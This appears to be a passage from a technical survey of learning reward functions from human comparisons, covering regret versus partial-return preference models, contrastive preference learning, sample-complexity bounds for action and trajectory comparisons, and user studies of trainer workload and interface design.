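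To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues had participants judge how a delivery van moved on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. Coins earned $1 and roadblocks cost $1. The participants learned these amounts and drove the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

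| Model | Average loss on answers not used for fitting |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

A loss of 0.57 means that the regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the partial return model. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. A second test supports the idea that people look beyond the rewards in a segment. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects improved more.

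Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the answers. With about 180 answers or more, both models led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. The partial-return model did this well only with extra comparisons that the researchers had collected specifically to improve it. Without them, its policy was worse than moving at random.

The participants knew the exact reward function, which real trainers usually cannot write down. The game also had no randomness, so judging the quality of the van's decisions amounted to the same thing as judging where it ended up, and the study cannot show which one the participants were doing.

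### Treating an advantage as a reward

If people judge by regret, the reward models in most earlier work were models of the optimal advantage. In their follow-up paper, Knox and colleagues explain that those methods still worked partly because the optimal advantage is a shaped version of the reward and so leads to the same optimal policy. The agent also learns quickly, because each reward shows immediately whether an action was right. In simulated grid worlds, an ordinary learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantage as its reward than with the true reward. Taking the action with the highest learned advantage, without any reinforcement learning, worked even better.

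However, a learned advantage is only an approximation, and equal-length comparisons do not determine what constant is added to it. Suppose the robot is in the dry corridor. A step forward has an advantage of 0, and a step back has an advantage of −2 because the robot then has to repeat the step. Adding 1.5 to every advantage fits the answers equally well and changes these two to 1.5 and −0.5. The robot still goes forward if it picks the action with the higher number, but if it treats the numbers as rewards, it earns +1 each time it goes forward and back, so it will pace back and forth instead of finishing its errand.

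Knox and colleagues found that the effect of mistaking the advantage for a reward can be predicted from loops, which are sequences of actions that return the agent to a state it has already visited. If any loop has a positive total reward, the agent avoids ending the run. If every loop has a negative total, the agent tries to end the run, even badly. Across 1,080 simulated training runs, this rule was highly predictive of whether treating the advantage as a reward helped or hurt.

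Their remedy is to let segments continue after the run has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. Comparisons with these segments bring the highest advantage in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. This greatly improved agents that treated the advantage as a reward and made little difference to agents that simply picked the action with the highest advantage. All the answers in these experiments came from a program that judged by regret, so the experiments show what happens if people judge the same way but did not test whether they do.

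### Can people be taught to judge differently?

A designer can try to get people to answer the way a preference model predicts, instead of looking for a model that fits how they already answer. Christiano and colleagues' instructions to judge only what happens in the clip were an informal attempt at this. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing it with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The table shows how often people chose the segment that each model ranks higher.

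| What the researchers did | Target model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each segment's return or regret | Partial return | 49% | 75% |
| | Regret | 56% | 76% |
| Taught people to calculate it | Partial return | 54% | 76% |
| | Regret | 69% | 75% |
| Taught it in the delivery game, then tested people in a space game | Partial return | 60% | 86% |
| | Regret | 73% | 73% |
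| Changed the wording of the question | Partial return | 55% | 65% |
| | Regret | 70% | 69% |

In all four control groups, regret matched people's answers better than partial return did, consistent with the 2022 study. People who had learned to judge by regret also agreed with the rule more, averaging 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.2 for people who had learned to judge by partial return.

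Displaying the numbers worked well, but it requires a known reward function, and a trainer is unnecessary when the reward function is known. Teaching is more practical, but it failed to shift people towards the regret model in the space game. Participants who had learned about regret found it harder to concentrate in that game and were less confident in their calculations. Untrained participants were already close to the regret model, which also left less room for improvement.

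Changing the question is the easiest option. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, and neither did a question about decision-making in a version of the game with random teleports. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people towards regret, although the researchers had meant it to make them judge by how good the outcome looked.

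The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only 9 or 10. The researchers also excluded many participants, including 33 of the 60 in the main experiment on wording, mostly for not understanding the game well enough. The large effects of displaying and teaching are fairly convincing, but the effects of particular wordings may not carry over to other tasks.

In most of the experiments, bringing the answers closer to a model also improved the reward functions learned with that model. The main exception was the group that had learned to judge by partial return in the delivery game. Its answers fitted the model well, but the resulting agents often performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the randomly chosen segments included too few pairs in which one van finished early to determine the constant per step. They added 50 such pairs, with answers calculated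 from the true reward, and performance improved. So even trainers who follow the assumed model closely can fail to convey a reward function if they are asked the wrong questions.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares whole trajectories to avoid choosing between the partial return and regret models. The two models agree on whole trajectories that start in the same state when outcomes are deterministic. But comparing whole trajectories requires the trainer to watch much more behaviour for each answer.

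### Learning a policy from judgements of regret

If people do judge by regret, an algorithm can learn from their comparisons without estimating the reward function. But a neural network trained to predict advantages may output numbers that are not the optimal advantages for any reward function. Hejna and colleagues solved this problem in 2023 with contrastive preference learning, which replaces the advantage with the policy.

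As in soft actor-critic, the goal includes a bonus for varied choices, here with a weight of $\alpha$. The optimal policy and its advantage then determine each other:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Substituting this into the regret model, and leaving out discounting, gives

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\alpha\sum_t \ln \pi(a_{1,t} \mid s_{1,t}) - \alpha\sum_t \ln \pi(a_{2,t} \mid s_{2,t})\Big)$$

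where $s_{1,t}$ and $a_{1,t}$ are the state and action at step $t$ of the first segment. The algorithm adjusts the policy until these probabilities match the trainer's answers. The score of a segment is now the log-probability that the policy would take the same actions.

Suppose the robot's only real choice is at the fork and $\alpha$ is 1. If the policy takes each turn half the time, the formula predicts that the trainer will prefer each two-step segment equally often. If the policy takes the dry turn 88 per cent of the time, the formula predicts that the trainer will prefer the dry segment 88 per cent of the time, because $\ln(0.88/0.12)$ is about 2. That matches a trainer who judges by regret. For one-step segments from the same state, with $\alpha = 1$, the formula reduces to the fraction in Frye and Feige's loss.

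The constant that other methods have to deal with separately can't arise here, because raising every log-probability in a state by the same amount would make the probabilities add up to more than 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that the learned policy is always optimal for some reward function, and that with unlimited answers from a trainer who follows the regret model, it is optimal for the trainer's own reward function.

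As with Frye and Feige's loss, a limited number of answers doesn't determine how likely untried actions should be. At the fork, a policy of 44 per cent dry, 6 per cent wet and 50 per cent back makes the same prediction as a policy of 88 per cent dry and 12 per cent wet. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the losing segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss for a comparison that the dry segment won is 0.44 for the first policy and 0.33 for the second, so the algorithm favours the second, which takes only actions that appear in the data.

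The experiments covered six simulated robot-arm tasks and used recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline learned a reward model first and then trained a policy on it. With exact state readings and each segment in only one comparison, the new method did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images, the two were about equal on most tasks, but the new method trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter as many parameters. A program generated the answers from regret, so the simulated trainer matched the method's assumption exactly.

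Hejna and colleagues also used 100 or 500 human answers per dataset for two simulated walking robots. They first trained a separate model to predict people's choices between segments, and used it to label many more pairs. The new method had a higher average score than the same competing method on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, the new method scored 48 and the competing method scored 72. According to Hejna and colleagues, a single person gave the answers in that dataset, following rules planned in advance, which may not have resembled regret.

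The method also requires the designer to know how heavily the trainer discounts the future, which is hard to find out. Like other methods that store advantages instead of rewards, it leaves the robot taking the long way round after the floor dries, and the trainer has to compare new segments to correct it. Researchers continue to build on the method, for instance in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025).

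## How much does each answer teach?

Proofs about what can be learned from a trainer's answers often assume an unlimited number of answers. Real trainers give a few hundred or a few thousand, so it matters how much each answer narrows down the reward function or the policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this depends on the difference between the two options' scores.

### Why lopsided comparisons teach little

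When one option scores much higher than the other, only the trainer's rare mistakes show how large the gap is. The trainer picks the worse option about once in 22,000 comparisons if the gap is 10, and about once in 163,000 if it is 12. Gaps of 1 and 3 are much easier to tell apart, because the trainer picks the better option 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when it is 3.

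The slope of the logistic curve makes this precise. Let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ be the chance that the trainer prefers an option with a lead of $x$. The faster this chance changes with $x$, the more the answers reveal about $x$. The slope is

$$\sigma'(x) = \frac{e^{-x}}{(1+e^{-x})^2} = \frac{1}{e^{x}(1+e^{-x})^2} = \frac{1}{2+e^{x}+e^{-x}}$$

so the difficulty of estimating the lead grows with the factor $2+e^x+e^{-x}$.

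If the trainer compares the same pair $n$ times, the share of answers favouring the better option has a standard error of $\sqrt{\sigma(1-\sigma)/n}$. Dividing this by the slope, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, gives the standard error of the estimated lead, $\sqrt{(2+e^x+e^{-x})/n}$. The last column of the table shows how many answers are needed to reduce the standard error of the lead to 0.25.

| Lead $x$ | Chance of preferring the leading option | $2+e^x+e^{-x}$ | Answers needed |
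|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 64 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 81 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 152 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 352,000 |

Long tasks can produce large leads between runs. Suppose a longer errand takes the robot past ten forks, and each wrong turn reduces the total reward by 1. A run with ten right turns leads a run with ten wrong turns by 10, so the factor for whole runs can reach 22,028. With twenty forks, it could reach 485 million. Two turns at the same fork differ by at most 1, so the factor for action comparisons never exceeds 5.1, however many forks there are.

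### Guarantees for the two formats

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* builds these factors into guarantees. For trajectory comparisons, it assumes that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as whether the floor is wet. The agent first explores without a trainer and collects pairs of runs that differ in ways the earlier pairs did not. The trainer then compares the runs in each pair, the algorithm fits the weights, and the agent plans with the resulting reward function. With high probability, the policy's expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable if the number of comparisons is of the order

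$$N_{\text{trajectory}} \approx \frac{\kappa^2 B^2 R^4 H^5 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. $R$ and $B$ are upper limits on the size of the features and the weights, and $\kappa$ is the factor $2+e^x+e^{-x}$ at the largest possible difference in return.

For action comparisons, the trainer judges two actions in the same state by their optimal Q-values. The algorithm learns an advantage function for each step of the run, and the agent takes the action with the highest advantage. For each step, the number of comparisons is of the order

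$$N_{\text{action}} \approx \frac{\kappa_{\text{adv}}^2 B^2 R^4 H^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$ is the factor at the largest possible size of an advantage. (The paper prints $\kappa$ with twice the maximum return in the exponents, but its own definition gives the maximum return itself, which is the version used here.)

On the errand with ten forks, $\kappa^2$ is about 19 million times as large as $\kappa_{\text{adv}}^2$. Action comparisons keep this benefit as long as the agent can recover from its mistakes. On Frye and Feige's island, a single step into the water ends the run, so one action can lose nearly the whole return, and the two factors would be similar.

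In both formats, the number of answers needed doesn't depend directly on the number of states, because the agent learns how the environment works by exploring it and the trainer only has to convey the reward or the advantages. An earlier algorithm collected answers while the agent was still learning about the environment, and its upper bound on the number of answers grows with the square of the number of states.

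The two formulas don't prove that a single action comparison teaches more than a single trajectory comparison, for several reasons:

- Both are upper bounds. They give numbers of answers that are sufficient, and far fewer may be enough.
- The action algorithm needs a separate set of answers for each of the $H$ steps, so its total grows with $H^3$. That is still less than $H^5$, but the difference is smaller than the formulas suggest at first sight.
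- $B$ limits the weights of the reward function in one formula and the weights of the advantage function in the other, so it may have quite different values. The second formula also requires features from which the advantage can be calculated as a weighted sum, although an advantage depends on everything that happens later.
- The trainer has to know the optimal Q-values, and extra answers don't help if the trainer is wrong about them.

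The paper's result for action comparisons also assumes that the agent already knows how the environment works, although the paper says that the exploration method from the trajectory version would remove this assumption.

### The worst pair and the typical pair

The large value of $\kappa$ comes from the largest possible difference between two runs, which may be very rare. If the robot picks each of its ten turns at random, two runs differ by 1.8 on average. The largest difference, 10, occurs in only about one in 524,000 pairs.

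Comparing whole runs can teach more per answer than comparing single turns. Suppose the designer wants to estimate the penalty for a wrong turn at each of ten forks, with a standard error of 0.25. Asking about one fork at a time takes 81 answers per fork, or about 810 in total. Comparing randomly chosen whole runs takes only about 260, because each answer contains some information about every fork where the two runs differ. This calculation assumes that the penalties add up, that the algorithm has a record of the turns in each run, and that the trainer judges ten turns at once as consistently as one. The trainer also has to watch two complete runs for each answer.

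The designer can therefore avoid much of the exponential penalty by pairing runs of similar quality. The penalty matters more when the pairs are deliberately uneven, as when Ibarz and colleagues matched an untrained agent's clips with an expert's. Those pairs took none of the trainer's time, but they mostly confirmed that the expert was better.

### When recorded comparisons leave the question open

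Choosing suitable pairs is possible only if the agent can still collect new runs. Zhan and colleagues study the offline case, in which the algorithm must use an existing set of comparisons. Their algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the answers almost as well as the best-fitting one. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable of these, measured against the average reward of a reference behaviour, such as the recorded runs. This discourages the agent from relying on behaviour that there is little data on.

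The number of comparisons needed again grows with $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$, but it also depends on coverage, meaning how well the recorded runs represent the behaviour that the agent should learn. Trajectory comparisons can fail even when each good action appears somewhere in the data. Suppose all the robot's recorded runs pass two junctions, and every run goes left at one and right at the other. Every run then has a total penalty of 1, whether the penalty of 1 applies only to right turns or only to left turns. Either way, the trainer has no preference between any two runs, so no number of comparisons between them would show whether the robot should go left twice or right twice. Comparing the two turns at each junction would show this directly.

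Zhan and colleagues prove that this kind of problem can occur even when the data cover every state and action that the best policy needs. The learned policy can then fall short of the best one no matter how many trajectory comparisons are collected. Unlike the formulas for $N$, this result is a lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid it without further assumptions. In general, the shortfall depends on how often the best policy's complete runs appear in the data, and long runs may appear very rarely. If the recorded behaviour takes the right action half the time at each of ten steps, only one run in 1,024 gets all ten right.

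For action comparisons, the data only need to cover the states that the best policy visits and the actions available there. Zhan and colleagues' guarantee also improves faster with more answers if the best action always leads the others by some minimum margin. At the original fork, the dry turn leads by 2, so the estimates for the two turns can each be off by almost 1 without changing the robot's choice. With such a margin, halving the permitted shortfall requires about twice as many answers instead of four times as many. They don't assume a margin in their result for trajectories, so part of the improvement comes from this assumption rather than from the format.

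### One label per run or one per step?

Even without lopsided pairs, a trajectory comparison has to convey information about many steps in a single answer. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate how much less efficient this makes learning. They begin with a simpler label than a comparison, a single number for each recorded run that may be noisy but equals the run's return on average. The reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, so the return of an $H$-step run lies between 0 and $H$.

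Their algorithm searches for per-step rewards that add up to roughly the right totals, and for a policy that does well even by a cautious estimate. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, it needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs, multiplied by a measure of how well the data cover the best policy's actions. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on the $H^4$ in general. When the data contain a reward for every step, the corresponding lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. If an algorithm can match that bound, doubling the length of the task multiplies the number of runs needed by 8 with a label for every step and by 16 with only one label per run.

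The extra factor of $H$ depends on the noise in the labels, which can range from 0 to $H$, and not on the difficulty of exploring. Ren and Xie's proof uses a task with a single state at each step, two actions and no randomness in what happens next. If the totals were exact, $H+1$ suitably varied runs of that task would be enough to calculate the difference between the two actions at every step.

Ren and Xie then replace the numbers with trajectory comparisons. Their guarantee has the same leading dependence on $H$, except that the number of runs is multiplied by about $1 + 1/\alpha$, where

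$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\left(2 + e^{\gamma H} + e^{-\gamma H}\right)$$

and $\gamma$ measures how consistently the trainer picks the run with the higher return. They treat $\alpha$ as a constant of the preference model, but the expression in brackets is the logistic factor again, so $1/\alpha$ grows exponentially with the length of the task. For $H = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$ it is about 44,000. It appears here to the first power, whereas the guarantee for trajectory comparisons in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* contains $\kappa^2$. The settings differ, but this suggests that the square may come from the proof rather than from the problem itself.

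The formula also implies that a trainer who makes occasional errors can teach more than the most consistent one. With $H = 10$, $1/\alpha$ falls to about 455 at $\gamma = 0.24$, because the trainer's occasional errors on close calls reveal how close those calls were. It rises again to about 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.1$, where the answers are mostly noise.

Ren and Xie's guarantee is compatible with Zhan and colleagues' proof that covering each action separately is not enough, because the two results rest on different assumptions about the data. Ren and Xie assume that the recorded runs come from a policy that chooses each action based only on the current state. At the two junctions, such a policy would make its turns independently, so some runs would go left twice and others right twice. The trainer's answers about those runs would show which is better. Zhan and colleagues allow any collection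 of runs, including one in which the first turn always determines the second.

### When only complete success counts

Learning from one label per run can take many more runs if the label is not a sum of rewards. Consider a task with $H$ steps and two choices at each step, where a run succeeds only if every choice is right and the label records only whether it succeeded. Nearly all runs fail, and the learner can't tell from a failure which choice was wrong. Ren and Xie prove that learning from such a dataset can take on the order of $2^H$ runs. By their formula, a policy for a 20-step task needs more than 262,000 runs before its expected shortfall can drop below one eighth. If every step were correctly marked as right or wrong, a single run would be enough, because when one choice is wrong, the other is right.

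Comparing two failed runs by outcome doesn't help either, because the outcomes are the same. A trainer who can recognise progress may still be able to say which run came closer, as the Enduro agent's trainers did. The trainer is then using information about the steps that isn't in the final outcome.

Other rules for combining the steps fall between these extremes. Ren and Xie show that learning remains feasible if the algorithm knows the rule and the rule belongs to a class that preserves enough information about the individual steps, both in the final outcome and in the calculation of each action's value.

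### Does the agent need step-by-step feedback?

Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie showed in 2025 that step-level feedback can be less necessary in offline learning than these exponential examples might suggest. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes the finding as a statistical equivalence between learning from outcomes and learning from rewards at each step. The equivalence applies when the data cover the behaviour of every policy under consideration, a stronger condition than covering only the best one.

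Chen and colleagues study agents that collect their own data as they learn. Their algorithm receives only the total reward for each run. It needs on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ runs, multiplied by the complexity of the models it fits and by a measure of how many different situations the agent's policies can reach. This is only about $H$ times as many runs as a comparable algorithm that receives a reward for every step. (The $H^3$ is not directly comparable with Ren and Xie's $H^4$, because Chen and colleagues scale the rewards so the total is at most 1.) The same guarantee holds for trajectory comparisons, up to a constant that depends on the trainer's consistency.

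The algorithm does this by estimating the rewards and the Q-values together. For each combination of estimates, it checks whether the rewards add up to the observed totals and whether the Q-values are consistent with those rewards. Among the combinations that fit well, it favours those with a high predicted return, which makes the agent try behaviour that might be good. Chen and colleagues show that the more obvious approach of fitting the reward model first and then exploring with it can fail. In the worst case, the agent keeps returning to a region where its new runs never correct the error in the reward model.

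If nothing happens by chance, the algorithm doesn't need a separate reward model. The reward for a step is then exactly the Q-value of the action minus the value of the next state:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s')$$

For the turn towards the wet corridor, this gives −3 − (−2) = −1, the reward for one step. The algorithm can therefore adjust its Q-values until these differences add up to the observed total for each run. When it finishes, the agent already has the Q-values it needs to choose its actions.

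However, Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which learning from outcomes alone takes far more runs. The agent knows how the environment works, and the reward function has $d$ adjustable numbers. With a reward after each step, an existing algorithm needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs. With only the total reward, every algorithm needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with $d$, because adding the two rewards hides the simple structure that an algorithm can exploit in the reward for each step. One label per run may therefore not be enough, even for a short task.

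These results concern numerical rewards for steps, not action comparisons, which also take later consequences into account.

### Comparisons or corrections?

When a trainer corrects a robot's run, the original and the improved version also form a pair. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how far corrections and other kinds of feedback narrow down the reward function. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the trainer never makes a mistake. Each answer then rules out every set of weights that would give the rejected run the higher return.

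They prove that unlimited comparisons narrow down the weights more than unlimited corrections. A correction pairs two runs from the same starting state, while a comparison can pair any two runs, including every pair a correction could produce. Suppose the robot works in two buildings with no passage between them, one with carpets and one with tiles. If each run stays on one kind of floor and all runs have the same length, corrections can't reveal whether the trainer prefers carpet or tiles, because both runs in a correction are on the same floor. Comparing runs from different buildings can reveal it. This preference makes no difference to what the robot should do until someone opens a passage and it has to choose between the two buildings.

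In this theorem, a correction is only evidence that one run is better than another, whereas Li and colleagues' method also uses the direction of the change. The theorem therefore shows that being able to compare runs from different starting points is useful, not that corrections are weak in general.

The ranking also changes when answers are limited. Larian and colleagues gave a simulated learner five pieces of feedback of one type in a small grid world and measured how many reward functions still fitted that feedback. Demonstrations left the fewest, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, which they interpret as a preference for staying put over continuing. A demonstration implies that each action is at least as good as every alternative in the same state, so it rules out many reward functions, while each answer of the other types adds only one restriction. With unlimited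 feedback, demonstrations fell to third place, behind comparisons and corrections, because they show which behaviour is best but not how the worse runs rank against each other.

### What a well-chosen question is worth

Larian and colleagues also tested how much the choice of questions matters. They generated 50 grid worlds with the same reward function and different layouts, and did the same for a game in which the agent has to reach a goal without touching lava. They set aside ten layouts of each for testing. A teaching algorithm picked the training layouts that together could rule out the most weights, then the most informative feedback within them. A second algorithm picked the same amount of feedback at random.

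Rewards learned from carefully chosen feedback led to optimal behaviour on the test layouts in the grid worlds and near-optimal behaviour in the lava game, whichever of the four types of feedback the learner received. Randomly chosen feedback did worse in every case. The number of layouts the teaching algorithm had to use depended on the type of feedback. In the lava game, it averaged 5.5 for demonstrations, 6.9 for corrections, 7.5 for comparisons and 12.0 for emergency stops.

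Emergency stops did better than comparisons in the lava game when feedback was chosen at random. The stops mostly came just before the agent entered the lava, which carries by far the largest penalty. Two randomly chosen runs seldom differ in whether they touch lava, so most comparisons gave no information about lava.

In these tests, the teaching algorithm had access to the true reward function and gave error-free answers, so it could work out in advance what each answer would rule out. Neither a human trainer nor a learning agent can do this. A real system has to estimate which questions will be informative. Christiano and colleagues' system did so from the disagreements between its reward models.

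## How much effort does each format take, and how accurate are the answers?

Theoretical guarantees based on the number of answers give each answer equal weight, whether the trainer looks for two seconds or watches a two-minute video. They also usually assume that the trainer's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model. Studies with real trainers show how much the effort per answer can vary and where the model fails to describe their mistakes.

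### Where the trainer's time goes

A trainer's total time is roughly

$$T = T_{\text{learn}} + N\,(t_{\text{watch}} + t_{\text{decide}}) + T_{\text{wait}}$$

where $T_{\text{learn}}$ is the time it takes to get to know the task and the software, $N$ is the number of answers, and $t_{\text{watch}}$ and $t_{\text{decide}}$ are the times spent watching and deciding for each one. $T_{\text{wait}}$ is the time the trainer has to stay alert between questions. The two formats distribute this work differently on the wet-floor errand:

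| Part of the work | Comparing the two complete runs | Comparing the two turns at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | 10 steps of video, or 6 if both play side by side | One view of the fork |
| Deciding | Weigh a puddle against two extra steps | Work out where each turn leads, then weigh the puddle against the two extra steps |
| Knowledge | How bad wet wheels are | How bad wet wheels are, that the floor is wet, and how long each route is |
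| Waiting | None, because the system can save up recordings | Until the robot reaches a fork, if it needs the answer before it moves |

The number of answers needed depends on what the designer wants to learn. On the longer errand with ten forks, estimating every penalty took about 810 comparisons of single turns or about 260 comparisons of whole runs. Comparing whole runs therefore saves time only if each comparison takes less than about three times as long as comparing single turns.

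Suppose a run lasts 30 seconds, the two videos play side by side, and the trainer then needs 2 seconds to decide. The 260 answers about whole runs take 2 hours and 19 minutes. If choosing between two turns takes 5 seconds, the 810 answers about turns take 1 hour and 8 minutes. Playing the videos at double speed cuts the time for whole runs to 1 hour and 14 minutes. With these invented but plausible times, playback speed matters about as much as the choice of format.

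Researchers disagree about whether actions or trajectories are easier to compare. Wirth and colleagues argue in their survey that trajectories are easier because the trainer can see the outcome instead of having to predict it. This holds only if the clips are long enough to show the consequences and short enough to remember, and if the difference that matters is visible on screen.

The argument for comparing actions is that a single choice is quicker to take in. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023) also point out, in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that a trainer comparing trajectories has to keep two of them in mind, an effort missing from the survey's argument. But choosing between actions is easy only if the trainer understands them and knows what each one leads to.

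Comparing the turns is quick and reliable if the trainer can see the puddle from the fork, but the trainer needs the video if the puddle is round a corner.

### What the workload questionnaire measures

Time alone doesn't show how tiring the work is, so many researchers use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how much effort they made, how frustrated or insecure they felt, and how well they think they did. The overall score is an average of the six ratings, with the success rating reversed so that a higher score means a heavier load.

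Kharyal and colleagues gave the questionnaire to the eight people who had rated clips of simulated robots. The raters found the work light, with an overall score of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Mental demand and effort each scored 2.29, and insecurity scored 1.29. The raters had some doubts about how well they had done, rating their own success 4.86 out of 7. That rating is reversed to 3.14 for the total, and it contributes more than any other item.

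A score like this is hard to interpret on its own, because an easy task lowers it as much as an easy format does. Kharyal and colleagues cite White and colleagues as finding that ratings take less mental effort than comparisons, but the Kharyal study had no group that compared clips.

### The same format can be easy or hard

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) kept the format fixed and varied how the system chose the trajectories. Its method keeps many guesses about the trainer's reward function and plans the best route for each. It then shows the trainer the two routes whose comparison would best distinguish between the guesses. If wet floors carry a penalty of 4 under one guess and none under another, the trainer sees a dry route and a wet one. The system can also alter the map, such as by turning a grass path into gravel, to create a choice that the original map doesn't offer.

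In a study, 25 people used three methods, answering six questions per task with each. One task was to carry a cup across a cluttered table without passing over electronics, and the other was to make a delivery while avoiding asphalt roads. The table gives medians. Its last two columns show the correlation between the learned and intended rewards, where 1 is perfect.

| How the system produced the pairs | NASA-TLX | Ease of choosing (1–7) | Accuracy, table | Accuracy, delivery |
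|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tung and colleagues' method | 1.83 | 6.0 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random routes on random maps | 2.67 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the current best guess | 2.33 | 5.0 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The most informative questions were also the easiest to answer. This isn't guaranteed, since being a close call can be what makes a question informative. Here the random routes didn't have to reach the goal, which made them hard to interpret. Participants saw the routes as arrows on a picture, so they had very little to watch.

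In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) made comparisons easier by telling trainers what to look at. Their robot first uses demonstrations to identify which aspects of the task the demonstrator neglected. It then asks trainers to compare options that differ in those aspects, and introduces the comparison with a sentence naming the uncertain aspect, such as the distance to a person.

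Twelve people tried this with a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee, using the targeted questions, the explanations, both, or neither. Targeting and explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better together. The explanations also reduced the workload, but targeting had no measurable effect on it.

The explanations can keep the robot from learning trade-offs. If the robot asks the trainer to think only about wet floors, the trainer picks the dry route however long it is, so the robot learns that puddles are bad but not how long a detour they justify. In Merker and colleagues' simulations with one neglected aspect, explanations helped for the first few questions, but performance then declined for this reason. Some participants noticed the problem too. One wasn't sure how much weight to give the named aspect, and another preferred to balance the aspects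 personally.

### Getting more out of each look

Hwang and colleagues instead reduced the number of clips the trainer has to watch. Ordinarily, 20 comparisons require 40 clips. In their best scheme, the trainer's favourite clip so far stays on the screen and the trainer compares it with one new clip at a time, so 20 comparisons require 21 clips. If the trainer prefers A to B and B to C, the system also records a preference for A over C. With clips in random order, 20 answers yield about 35 pairs on average.

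Thirty-five people used three schemes. Their average satisfaction out of 5 was 2.20 for the ordinary scheme, 3.00 for a version that always keeps the most recent clip, and 3.93 for the version that keeps the favourite, with higher scores also meaning less stress. People said it was convenient to compare new clips with a favourite. They may also have found it easy because the answer rarely changes: in 20 comparisons, a new clip replaces the favourite fewer than three times on average. Because the method infers pairs from people's answers, one wrong answer can produce several wrong pairs, and circular preferences break the method's main assumption.

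*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets trainers judge many clips at once. The screen shows all the clips from a round in a circular chart that places similar ones together. The trainer selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. The system then draws as many pairs from the two groups as there are clips in the larger one, so a group of five and a group of three give five pairs. Pairing every clip in one group with every clip in the other would give 15, but agents trained that way often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

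Ten people who work with reinforcement learning used the group tool and an ordinary one for 21 minutes each to teach a one-legged robot to hop forward. The group tool produced 86.7 per cent more preferences, counted as pairs rather than as decisions the participants made. Measured against the task's true reward, 10.8 per cent of the group tool's pairs were wrong, compared with 12.8 per cent of the ordinary tool's. For every 100 pairs from the ordinary tool, 13 of them wrong, the group tool gave about 187, 20 of them wrong.

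Agents trained with the group tool did better in seven of the ten cases. Their average reward was 1,043, compared with 648 for the ordinary tool, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated the group tool more efficient and useful but harder to use. One of the most successful participants called the ordinary tool "less cognitively demanding".

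Simulations by Kompatscher and colleagues suggest that grouping alone does not produce better agents. With the same number of pairs from each method, groups picked by an algorithm led to worse agents than ordinary pairs did. Groups that a simulated trainer picked to cover the whole range from bad to good led to better agents than the algorithm's groups. But the simulated trainer knew the true rewards, while a person has to find such groups by eye.

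### What people miss in a video

A visible outcome makes trajectories easier to judge only if people notice it. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin, then interviewed them. One participant had overlooked a minor collision between the can and the table. Others wanted to judge grip force or power use, neither of which shows in a video. One treated knocking over the can as a grave mistake until they saw that the robot could still pick it up, so their criteria changed partway through. Another called the work "incredibly tedious".

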